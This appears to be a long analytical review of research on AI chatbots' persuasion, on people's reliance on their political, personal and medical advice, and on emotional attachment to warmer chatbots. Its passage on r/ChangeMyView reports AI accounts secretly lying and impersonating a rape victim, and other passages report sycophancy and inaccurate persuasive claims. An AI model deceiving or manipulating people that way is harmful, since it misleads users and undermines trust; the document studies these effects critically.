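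The information prompt, the most persuasive in the 2025 opinion experiments, provides better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different methods. In the first petition experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion prompts, but it increased signatures by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points, respectively). In the second experiment, for which the researchers had preregistered this comparison, the information prompt was again among the best at changing opinions but came last of eight at producing signatures.

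| Strategy in the 2026 experiment | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Combine any of the other strategies | 23.7 points |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Ask for increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 points |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 points |

The strategies not shown in the table fell between the best and the worst, which differed by only 7.5 points. All eight worked, so a campaign could choose a mediocre strategy and still get most of the effect.

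Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising supporters are different tasks. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already did. This makes sense, since someone who already wants to protect trees needs a reason to act now more than another fact about trees. A government that tests only whether chatbots change opinions could therefore miss their ability to mobilise people who already agree.

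### The steps between a conversation and a vote

A chatbot has to reach voters before it can change their votes. Ben Tappin, who co-wrote the AISI persuasion studies, points out in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more influence than a highly persuasive one with an average audience.

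Voters also have to be willing to talk to a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested this with advertisements on Meta's platforms. They first spent about $200 on an advertisement that invited people to talk with a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. They then offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw this offer, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. Participants in the AISI experiments also had to write at least two messages, but they had already agreed to take part in a paid study.

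Voters who do talk to a chatbot will also hear from the other side. In the British experiments, each participant heard one chatbot argue for one position and no opposing argument. During an election, the chatbot competes with news, friends and many other messages. Washingtonian (2024) cites an estimate that Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone. If two campaigns reach the same voters with equally good chatbots, their effects should roughly cancel out, even if the chatbots are very persuasive.

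Some of the effect then fades before election day. In the first 2025 experiment, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found a similar decline in the United States. Support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants was about 13 percentage points higher immediately after a conversation and about 5 points higher five weeks later.

Finally, a changed opinion does not always change a vote. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to support high-speed rail may still vote for a party that opposes it, because they care more about hospitals or have always voted that way. Lin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having chatbots argue for candidates and asking people how they would vote. But because the ballot is secret, they too measured what people said they would do.

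### How a ten-point effect shrinks

Multiplying these steps gives a rough idea of how many votes a campaign could change. The table does this for an electorate of a million people, first under cautious assumptions and then under ones that favour the chatbot. The cautious figures for willingness to talk and for fading come from experiments, and the rest are guesses. Both cases assume that a ten-point effect means ten in every 100 people change sides on the issue, which is convenient but not generally true.

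| Step | Cautious | People left | Favourable | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the invitation | 50% | 500,000 | 80% | 800,000 |
| Have a conversation | 0.88% | 4,400 | 10% | 80,000 |
| Change sides on the issue | 10% | 440 | 10% | 8,000 |
| Are not won back by opponents | 50% | 220 | 80% | 6,400 |
| Remain persuaded on election day | 40% | 88 | 80% | 5,120 |
| Vote differently as a result | 20% | 18 | 50% | 2,560 |

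The campaign changes 18 votes in a million in the cautious case and 2,560 in the favourable case. The larger figure is about a quarter of a percentage point, which could decide a very close election.

Reach and willingness to talk explain most of the difference between the cautious and favourable results. Together they multiply the result by 18, while the last three steps together multiply it by eight. A more persuasive chatbot would raise the total much less. If its effect rose from 10 points to 15.9, the estimate for the most persuasive combination in the 2025 experiments, the cautious total would rise from 18 votes to 28.

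The calculation leaves out mobilisation. People who choose to talk with a candidate's chatbot may already like the candidate, in which case few would change sides. The petition results suggest that such supporters might be the easiest to persuade to act, for example by volunteering or voting.

### The cost of each persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. In their two survey experiments, with more than 10,000 people in total, chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or real campaign advertisements. They then added the cost of reaching people. With the unpaid Meta advertisement, each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for running the model. If a conversation wins over 5% of people in the long term, each persuaded person costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about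 $74.

Chen and colleagues made much less favorable assumptions about ordinary advertising. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in the real world, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. They also used the higher of two price estimates, $50 per 1,000 views. Dividing the resulting $0.05 per view by 0.0005 gives $100.

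Changing either choice makes advertising cheaper than chatbots. With the median expert's estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. With Google's prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, it would cost $5 to $16 even if only 1% of the effect survived. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot effect in the same way, although they acknowledge that people on Prolific seemed more willing to engage with the chatbot than people they recruited through Meta. Their estimates therefore give little reason to think chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

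In these estimates, a "persuaded voter" is also only someone who now supports a policy. At the price Chen and colleagues paid for Meta recruitment, the 4,400 conversations in the cautious example above would cost about $16,000, or roughly $900 per changed vote.

The comparison may have shifted, because the experiments used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. Newer models may make a conversation more persuasive, but they don't make it easier to get people to start one.

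### Whether participants say what researchers want to hear

Participants can infer from a one-sided argument which answer the researchers want, and they may give it to be helpful or because they worry about their payment. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the long follow-up to the 2026 contest makes this explanation unlikely, because AI still had an effect of 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3).

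This is good evidence that demand effects do not explain the whole effect, but it cannot show how much of the original 12.9 points they explain. If 5 points were politeness that disappeared within a day and the other 7.9 faded to 1.9, the researchers would have recorded the same figures. Some participants may also have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it to be consistent.

Comparisons between persuaders are more informative. People who talked with debaters got the same hint as people who talked with AI, because both partners argued for one side and participants were not told whether their partner was human or AI. Demand effects should therefore mostly cancel out in AI's lead over humans. They should also mostly cancel out in the differences between prompts in 2025, since a chatbot that tells stories reveals its side about as clearly as one that lists facts. However, AI wrote much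 longer messages than the debaters, which could have made the wanted answer more obvious.

Measuring real actions also helps, because a donation costs money and a signature puts a person's name and email address on a petition. But someone could still sign to please the researchers, especially when the form is part of the study. That motive would be absent from a real campaign, although some pressure to be agreeable is normal there and also helps doorstep canvassers. The follow-up does not show how much the wish to please researchers affected donations, because after four and a half months neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

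### Chatbots in real campaigns

American campaigns already use chatbots of this kind. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) describes companies that train bots to sound like candidates and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, which helps shape later messages. Aaron Sheeks, chief executive of one such company, Akillion, told NPR that many of his current clients were running for office.

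Another company, Convos, sends mass texts for campaigns, hoping to start conversations between voters and an AI model trained on the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. Its co-founder, Tom Carroll, told Deseret News (2026) that recipients can reply at any time for the rest of the campaign. This could help counter the fading of persuasion over time, since a voter who returns in the last week gets the argument close to election day.

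These accounts are good evidence that campaigns buy chatbots, but they only weakly support the claim that the chatbots win votes, because Sheeks and Carroll both sell them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a Convos case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, but Convos has an obvious interest in presenting its own work as a success. On covert influence operations, they cite a September 2026 report about misuse from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and say only that such operations "reportedly" use AI in two-way conversations.

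Broader figures on AI use in campaigns are even less informative about chatbots. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that more than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, but this could mean writing emails or making videos. It also warns that AI-made ads may backfire. Chatbots may not have the same problem once a conversation starts, since Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasion between a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that said it was an AI. An AI label could still make people less likely to reply at all.

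A campaign could measure the effect of its chatbot on turnout, because many US states let campaigns see who voted, though not for whom. But texting a random half of voters and comparing turnout between the halves would require a very large sample. Suppose 1% of people who get a text have a conversation, and the conversation raises their turnout by 5 percentage points. Turnout among everyone texted would then rise by only 0.05 points. With a standard deviation of 50 points, typical of a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the sample-size formula for the AISI experiments gives about 16 million people per group. If the campaign waited for people to reply and then randomly gave them either the persuasive chatbot or a neutral one, about 1,600 per group would be enough.

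### Small effects so far and the possibility of repeated use

Critics of the more alarming forecasts accept the experimental results but doubt that they carry over to ordinary life. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit both good and bad uses of persuasive AI. Anti-smoking campaigns, for example, would have the same trouble starting conversations as political campaigns. His argument fits the evidence from Meta, where fewer than one person in a hundred had even a short conversation.

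In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates that AI is more persuasive overall than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. He defines persuasion broadly, to include getting attention, building relationships and deceiving people. He accepts that AI beat experts in the 2026 contest, but gives more weight to his impression that AI has little influence in the world.

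That impression is weak evidence about what a chatbot can do once someone is listening, because its influence could be low only because few people are exposed to it. Even a real effect on turnout could be almost impossible to notice, as the sample-size example shows. Linch's broad definition partly avoids the objection about exposure because it counts reaching people as part of the skill, but it answers a different question from the one AISI tested.

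Linch also describes a case where AI persuaded people who had not joined a study. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. According to Linch, the AI seems to have changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. Some of the accounts told serious lies, and one posed as a rape victim. This suggests that AI can persuade people outside paid surveys. However, people on this forum have asked for opposing arguments, and the accounts used false identities, which the AISI experiments did not test.

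The strongest reason to expect larger effects is that many people already talk with chatbots regularly. These conversations don't need an advertisement to start them, so the steps that most reduce a campaign's effect would hardly matter. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's real influence may depend on how often people use it, and that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects.

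Small effects could add up over repeated conversations. Suppose an ordinary chatbot moves someone's opinion by one point in each weekly conversation. If 40% of an effect remains after a month and it fades at a constant rate, about 81% remains after a week. The total then levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5 points. This assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction and works as well as the first. The total would be lower if people tired of similar arguments, and could be close to zero if the chatbot mostly agreed with whatever each user already believed.

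A consistent push could come from the company that controls the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain political power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. A company that made its model lean slightly towards one party could influence all of its regular users, while a campaign would have to persuade each of them to start a conversation.

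## Relying on chatbots for political information and personal advice

People mostly use chatbots for things such as facts, explanations or advice. Even when a chatbot isn't being used to persuade, it can do harm if people rely on it when it is wrong. In 2025, AISI researchers published two studies of such reliance, one on political information and one on personal advice.

### How researchers measure overreliance

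When researchers know the correct answers, they can measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people follow, and underreliance as the share of correct advice that they reject.

The overall rate at which people follow advice can hide both problems. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. Ben and Carla each follow its advice 75 times.

| | Ben | Carla |
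|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 15 | 3 |
| Share of right advice rejected | 25% | 10% |
| Share of wrong advice followed | 75% | 15% |

Ben follows three-quarters of everything, right or wrong. Carla usually notices a mistake.

For numerical questions, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

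Suppose Anna guesses that 40% of British adults own a bicycle, a chatbot tells her 80%, and she settles on 70%. Her weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way to the chatbot's answer. The score would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the advice matches the first guess, because the denominator is zero.

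A weight of 0.75 is not too high or too low in itself. If the true figure is 80%, Anna should have moved further. If it is 45%, the advice increased her error from 5 points to 25. Over many questions, the best weight depends on how accurate each side is. If Anna's errors and the chatbot's are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

V(Anna) / (V(Anna) + V(chatbot))

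where V is the average squared error. A weight of 0.75 is ideal if the chatbot's average squared error is a third of Anna's. If they are equally accurate, she should go only halfway.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Luettgau and colleagues ran a survey around the time of the July 2024 election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics.

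The researchers describe the 13% figure as measuring chatbot use in the week before the election for information relevant to people's vote. But the survey asked more broadly whether people had sought information or advice on "UK current affairs or political issues" in the last four weeks. Someone who asked ChatGPT a single question about the cost of living three weeks before the election would count. The 13% is therefore better evidence of how many people used chatbots for news and politics during the campaign than of how many used them to decide how to vote.

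### Whether chatbots inform people as well as search engines

For the trials, Luettgau and colleagues recruited another 2,858 people through Prolific. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two randomly chosen subjects of the four and rated the statements again. The other two subjects showed how much people's ratings changed without research.

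In the main comparison, some people used a chatbot, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and others used a search engine. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, especially on the subjects they had researched. The two groups improved by about the same amount.

In separate trials, everyone used GPT-4o, but some people's version was instructed to persuade them or to be "as sycophantic as possible". These people still learned about as much as the others. The sycophantic chatbot's instructions included the participant's political opinions, such as whether prison sentences should be harsher, but not their ratings of the factual statements, so it could flatter someone's politics and still give them correct figures.

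Some of the statements were poor tests of knowledge. The researchers treated as true the statement that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, but renewables provide about half of the country's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. They treated as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some have. A participant who learned the correct facts would lose marks on both. These mistakes probably didn't favour either group, because everyone rated the same statements, but they make a real difference between chatbots and search harder to detect. The researchers also didn't formally calculate how many participants they needed, so chatbots could still be slightly better or worse than search.

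Search engines and chatbots have since become more alike. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now provide AI summaries and that newer chatbots can usually search the web, which their trials did not test.

A chatbot may inform people better when it can draw on a reliable source. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the November 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved people's answers to in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence.

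### Why chatbots can inform people and still persuade them

The political-knowledge trials measured what people knew, while the experiments in which chatbots instructed to persuade moved opinions by about ten points measured what people thought. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can change someone's opinion by choosing which true facts to tell them.

A chatbot could increase a participant's knowledge score while moving their opinion in either direction, depending on which true statements it included. Luettgau and colleagues counted as true both that migrants from Europe have recently paid more in taxes than they received in benefits, and that most research finds non-EU migrants cost the British economy more than they add to it. A chatbot arguing for more immigration could mention only the first statement, and one arguing for less could mention only the second.

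The chatbots also had different instructions about accuracy. In the knowledge trials, the persuasive version of GPT-4o had to use only true information and logical arguments. In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive combinations produced many claims, 30% of which the fact-checking model rated inaccurate. The knowledge trials therefore show that a persuasive chatbot instructed to be accurate can leave people better informed, but not that one without that instruction would do the same.

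The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* says that people became better informed even when chatbots "were prompted to be more persuasive", but does not mention the accuracy rule. It adds that other research by the institute shows models becoming more persuasive, and that their effects need monitoring.

### The personal-advice trial

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what people did after a conversation. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults each chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. A computer then assigned each person to one of nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The ninth, the control group, discussed a hobby or interest.

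The eight advice groups covered every combination of three choices:

- The chatbot's instructions either emphasised safety or mentioned it only minimally.
- The chatbot gave either specific actions or general advice.
- The chatbot either received the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers, or knew nothing about them in advance.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). The control group had talked with a chatbot about hobbies. The researchers had not asked that chatbot to give advice, but it made about four suggestions in every ten exchanges. Most of the 75.6% therefore reflects something that also happens when people talk about hobbies, such as getting suggestions that are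 easy to follow or tending to say yes when a researcher asks.

Among people who discussed each subject, 73.0% followed advice about health, 70.5% about relationships and 64.8% about careers. All three figures are below 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them for a somewhat different set of participants.

Giving chatbots personal information about users raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, a difference with an interval of 0.2 to 8 points. The other two choices had no detectable effect. The personalised chatbots did not give more advice, so Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the personalised advice fitted people's situations better. Personal details may matter more here than in political persuasion because good advice about a job depends on the job, while the best argument for high-speed rail is much the same for everyone. Chatbots that remember months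 of conversations could have a larger effect, but the trial did not test this.

### How the researchers checked the advice for harm

A small language model filtered out harmful messages before participants saw them. To train it, the researchers had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade examples of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful).

After the study, the researchers read the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. Instructions that emphasised safety did not measurably reduce the number of these messages, but there were so few that the trial could easily have missed a reduction.

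The 0.09% figure is probably an underestimate, because reading the flagged messages reveals false alarms but not harmful messages that the filter missed. The filter was 96% accurate at separating safe examples from harmful ones, but this test left out the middle grade, where mistakes are most likely. It was 70% accurate at assigning the exact grade.

The experts also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers removed the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples before training the filter. This made the data cleaner, but the filter learned mainly from clear cases, while much personal advice is a matter of judgement.

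Advice can also be bad without being dangerous. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in which Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that chatbots tended to side with users on personal matters, even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour. A chatbot that tells someone they were right in a quarrel with their sister might pass a safety check and still make the quarrel worse. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between the chatbot's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. But in a later exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them or sought their approval.

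### Well-being after the conversation

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, sleep and anxiety into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people in the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group (interval 0.03 to 0.15). This is not surprising, since they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem while the control group talked about something they enjoyed. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

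People who received personalised advice scored slightly higher at the follow-up than people who received other advice, but no higher than the control group. People who followed the advice felt better than those who did not. The same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies, so the advice on personal problems was probably not the reason. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

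The trial therefore provides no evidence that advice from GPT-4o improved people's well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. But someone who gets good advice about a pension or a mole on their arm may be much better off without feeling any happier three weeks later.

### Whether 75% is overreliance

The trial shows that people rely on chatbots for personal advice, but it can't show how often they rely on them too much. People like Ben and Carla would both report following 75% of the advice, and the filter had removed much of the bad advice that would have shown how they differ.

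People also reported their own behaviour. Some may have said yes to please the researchers, forgotten what they did, or counted something they had planned to do anyway. Researchers could count signatures in the petition experiments, but checking whether someone had an honest talk with their manager is much harder.

The trial also didn't compare the chatbot with a human adviser. The 75% rate would be ordinary if people follow a friend's suggestions just as often. Luettgau and colleagues call the rate surprising because earlier research found that people often reject advice, particularly from machines. But much of that research used tasks unlike a 20-minute conversation about a problem the person had chosen.

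GPT-4o graded the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation, based on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and 62% of people who rated their problem as very serious followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 62% is the lowest rate for any level of seriousness, so people with very serious problems seem to have been somewhat more cautious. The researchers also did not assign serious problems or risky advice at random. And people should often follow high-stakes advice, such as when they describe chest pain and the chatbot tells them to see a doctor.

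Even if nearly all the advice is good, the rare bad advice matters more when people often follow what they are told. Luettgau and colleagues put the number of ChatGPT users at about 800 million. If a fifth of them regularly ask for personal advice, that is 160 million people. If each had one conversation like those in the trial, but without the filter, about 1.5 million would see a potentially harmful message. If 75% followed it, about 1.1 million people would act on harmful advice. These figures are only rough because people might reject harmful advice more often than good advice.

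### When chatbots give medical advice

A university trial provides better evidence about errors, because doctors had agreed on the right answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 UK participants up to two of ten medical cases and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant.

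A computer assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's.

The models knew a lot about the cases, but much of this knowledge never reached the participants' answers.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole case | Named one in conversation with a participant |
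|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants chose the right course of action in about 43% of cases, with no significant difference between the groups.

Part of the problem was that people didn't tell the chatbots enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the first message left out important information. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbots correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

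The rest of the problem was that people, like Ben, could not tell right advice from wrong. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations but in only about a third of final answers, so people left out roughly half of the useful suggestions. These omissions look like underreliance, but stubbornness alone does not explain them. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

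Chatbots matched search engines in the political trials but did worse than people's usual sources at identifying illnesses. One likely reason is that participants in the political trials knew which subjects to look up, while a patient may not know to mention a stiff neck. The medical trial also used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Its participants were not ill, and might have taken more care if they had been.

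### Experiments with wrong advice

The most direct test of overreliance is to deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. AISI's personal-advice trial avoided giving wrong advice because participants were discussing their real lives. University researchers have come closer to the direct test by using tasks where a mistake does less harm.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on experiments by researchers at three French and Italian universities. When people had access to AI advice that was often wrong, the share who said "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. If both figures are shares of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Many participants would have been safer without the AI because they would have recognized that they didn't know the answer. People's confidence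 rose from 30% to 76%, and paying them for correct answers hardly helped.

Doubting a chatbot's advice does not always stop people from following it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a pilot study in which a chatbot gave a few participants a mixture of good and deliberately bad advice on computer security. Some distrusted the bad advice and ignored it, but at least one distrusted it and followed it anyway. Another received wrong advice about antivirus software and firewalls and still said they trusted the chatbot overall. The pilot was far too small to show how common these responses are.

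People reject some bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. But a wrong answer can come with a good explanation. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, describes a study where participants rated inaccurate medical answers from AI about as highly as answers from doctors. Together, these findings suggest that people judge advice largely by how convincing it sounds, so they can reject absurd advice and still accept plausible mistakes.

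### The size of the reliance trials

AISI's two reliance studies are much smaller than its persuasion experiments. Their trials had 5,160 participants in total, about an eighth of the 42,357 in the 2025 political study. Gausen writes in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that her AISI team has studied nearly 100,000 participants, though this total probably counts many people more than once. University studies of reliance can be even smaller. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) had 295 participants.

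The personal-advice trial was large enough to detect the 16-point difference between the advice groups and the control group. But with about 970 people per group, it had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a 4.1-point effect of personalisation. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 1,700 people per group.

The trial was least able to detect serious harm to a minority of users. By the follow-up, between 6% and 8% of people in each group had developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or had got noticeably worse. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference between the groups. But only about 240 people in the control group completed the follow-up, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more. If chatbot advice had raised the rate from 7% to 10%, the researchers would probably have missed it.

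Detecting a rise from 7% to 8% would take about 11,000 people in each of two groups. AISI has already recruited more people than that to study political opinions.

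## Emotional reliance on chatbots over weeks

People can decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice after one conversation, but attachment usually takes longer to form, so researchers have to bring the same people back many times and track how their feelings change. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked with a friendly chatbot every weekday became more interested in AI companionship than people who talked with a cold one. Among a separate group who had only one conversation, the chatbot's friendliness made no detectable difference a month later.

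Dropout probably did not distort the results much. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions of the chatbot.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, includes a survey of 2,028 UK adults. In the previous year, 33% of respondents had used AI for emotional purposes; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The report's summary gives the 33% figure as "over a third".

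The report does not include the survey question, but its chart is labeled as covering AI use for "companionship, emotional support, and social interaction". This broad category would include both someone who once complained to ChatGPT about their boss and someone who talks to a virtual partner every night. Of the people who had used AI in this way, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

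The sample size and all three percentages match those in the sign-up survey for the month-long trial, so the two surveys are almost certainly the same. Kirk and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific and matched them to the census on age, gender and race. But everyone in the sample was signing up for a month of conversations with AI, and people who already used AI heavily were far more likely to have sought emotional support from it. The survey may therefore overstate how common seeking such support is among the public.

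The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports a separate survey of 2,000 adults, in which 31% of regular users had used language models for personal and emotional support. The share of all adults would be lower. The survey therefore measured something different from the earlier finding, although the two seem to agree.

The UK AI Security Institute also looked for signs of dependence on a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a companion app. During an outage in June, posting rose to more than 30 times the usual 33 posts an hour, and many people described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep. The posts show that some users felt real distress, but not how many did. Even 1,000 posts an hour is only one for every 2,500 of the forum's roughly 2.5 million members.

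### How the researchers made a chatbot warmer or colder

The month-long trial used Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. As the model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Kirk and colleagues changed the numbers at one layer:

new activity = ordinary activity + λ × steering vector

The steering vector is another list of numbers. To find it, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one formal. A computer then adjusted the vector until adding it made friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made formal ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector is applied. The five versions in the trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the ordinary model. The friendly versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences.

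A prompt could also make a chatbot friendly, but participants might override the prompt by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In a simulated test of such requests, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. But the steered model in this test used doses of −1.5 and 1.5, and the weaker doses in the trial may be easier to override.

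The vector changed the model's sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its friendliness. The sycophancy score rose from 37% at the lowest dose the researchers tested to 89% at the highest. Some effects of the warm versions may therefore come from agreement and flattery.

The computer also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. People were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them. The 1,506 people who had a single conversation came from the same Prolific pool but took part in a separate study, so comparing them with the month-long group is less reliable than comparing the warm and cold versions.

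### What changed over the month

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Differences are in points on a 0-to-100 scale, except in the last two rows.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
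| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the friendliness of 100 models and found that the median model from 2025 corresponds to a dose of 0.28, so commercial chatbots may already be fairly close to the most attractive level.

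In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more. The researchers emphasise that people tired of the warm chatbots, which explains only about half of the change.

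People's sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" that grows while "liking" declines, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. But most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. The question meant something different that week, and people may have felt sadder because they were saying goodbye to something familiar.

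At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation. 44% accepted, although they earned a fixed wage and got no extra pay for the time. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one conversation. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye, but this treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 44% said goodbye after a month, the ratio implies that about 28% did after one conversation, so goodbyes were roughly one and a half times as likely after a month. Warm and cold versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

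Participants easily noticed the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, but it had little effect on their attachment. *Tailored to you* similarly found that closeness to AI depended more on sustained use than on personalisation. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, an exploratory five-week study of 149 people, attachment also increased over time.

### How many people showed signs of dependence

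Averages can hide a minority who become dependent. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month, and sorted people into four groups.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Sadness fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers say that the 23.0% of people whose liking fell and whose sadness rose displayed "signals of dependency formation". This label is too strong. Only the direction of each change counts, so the group includes people whose liking and sadness changed only slightly. Sadness rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% would show both, which is more than the 23.0% who did. In most people, liking and sadness rose or fell together.

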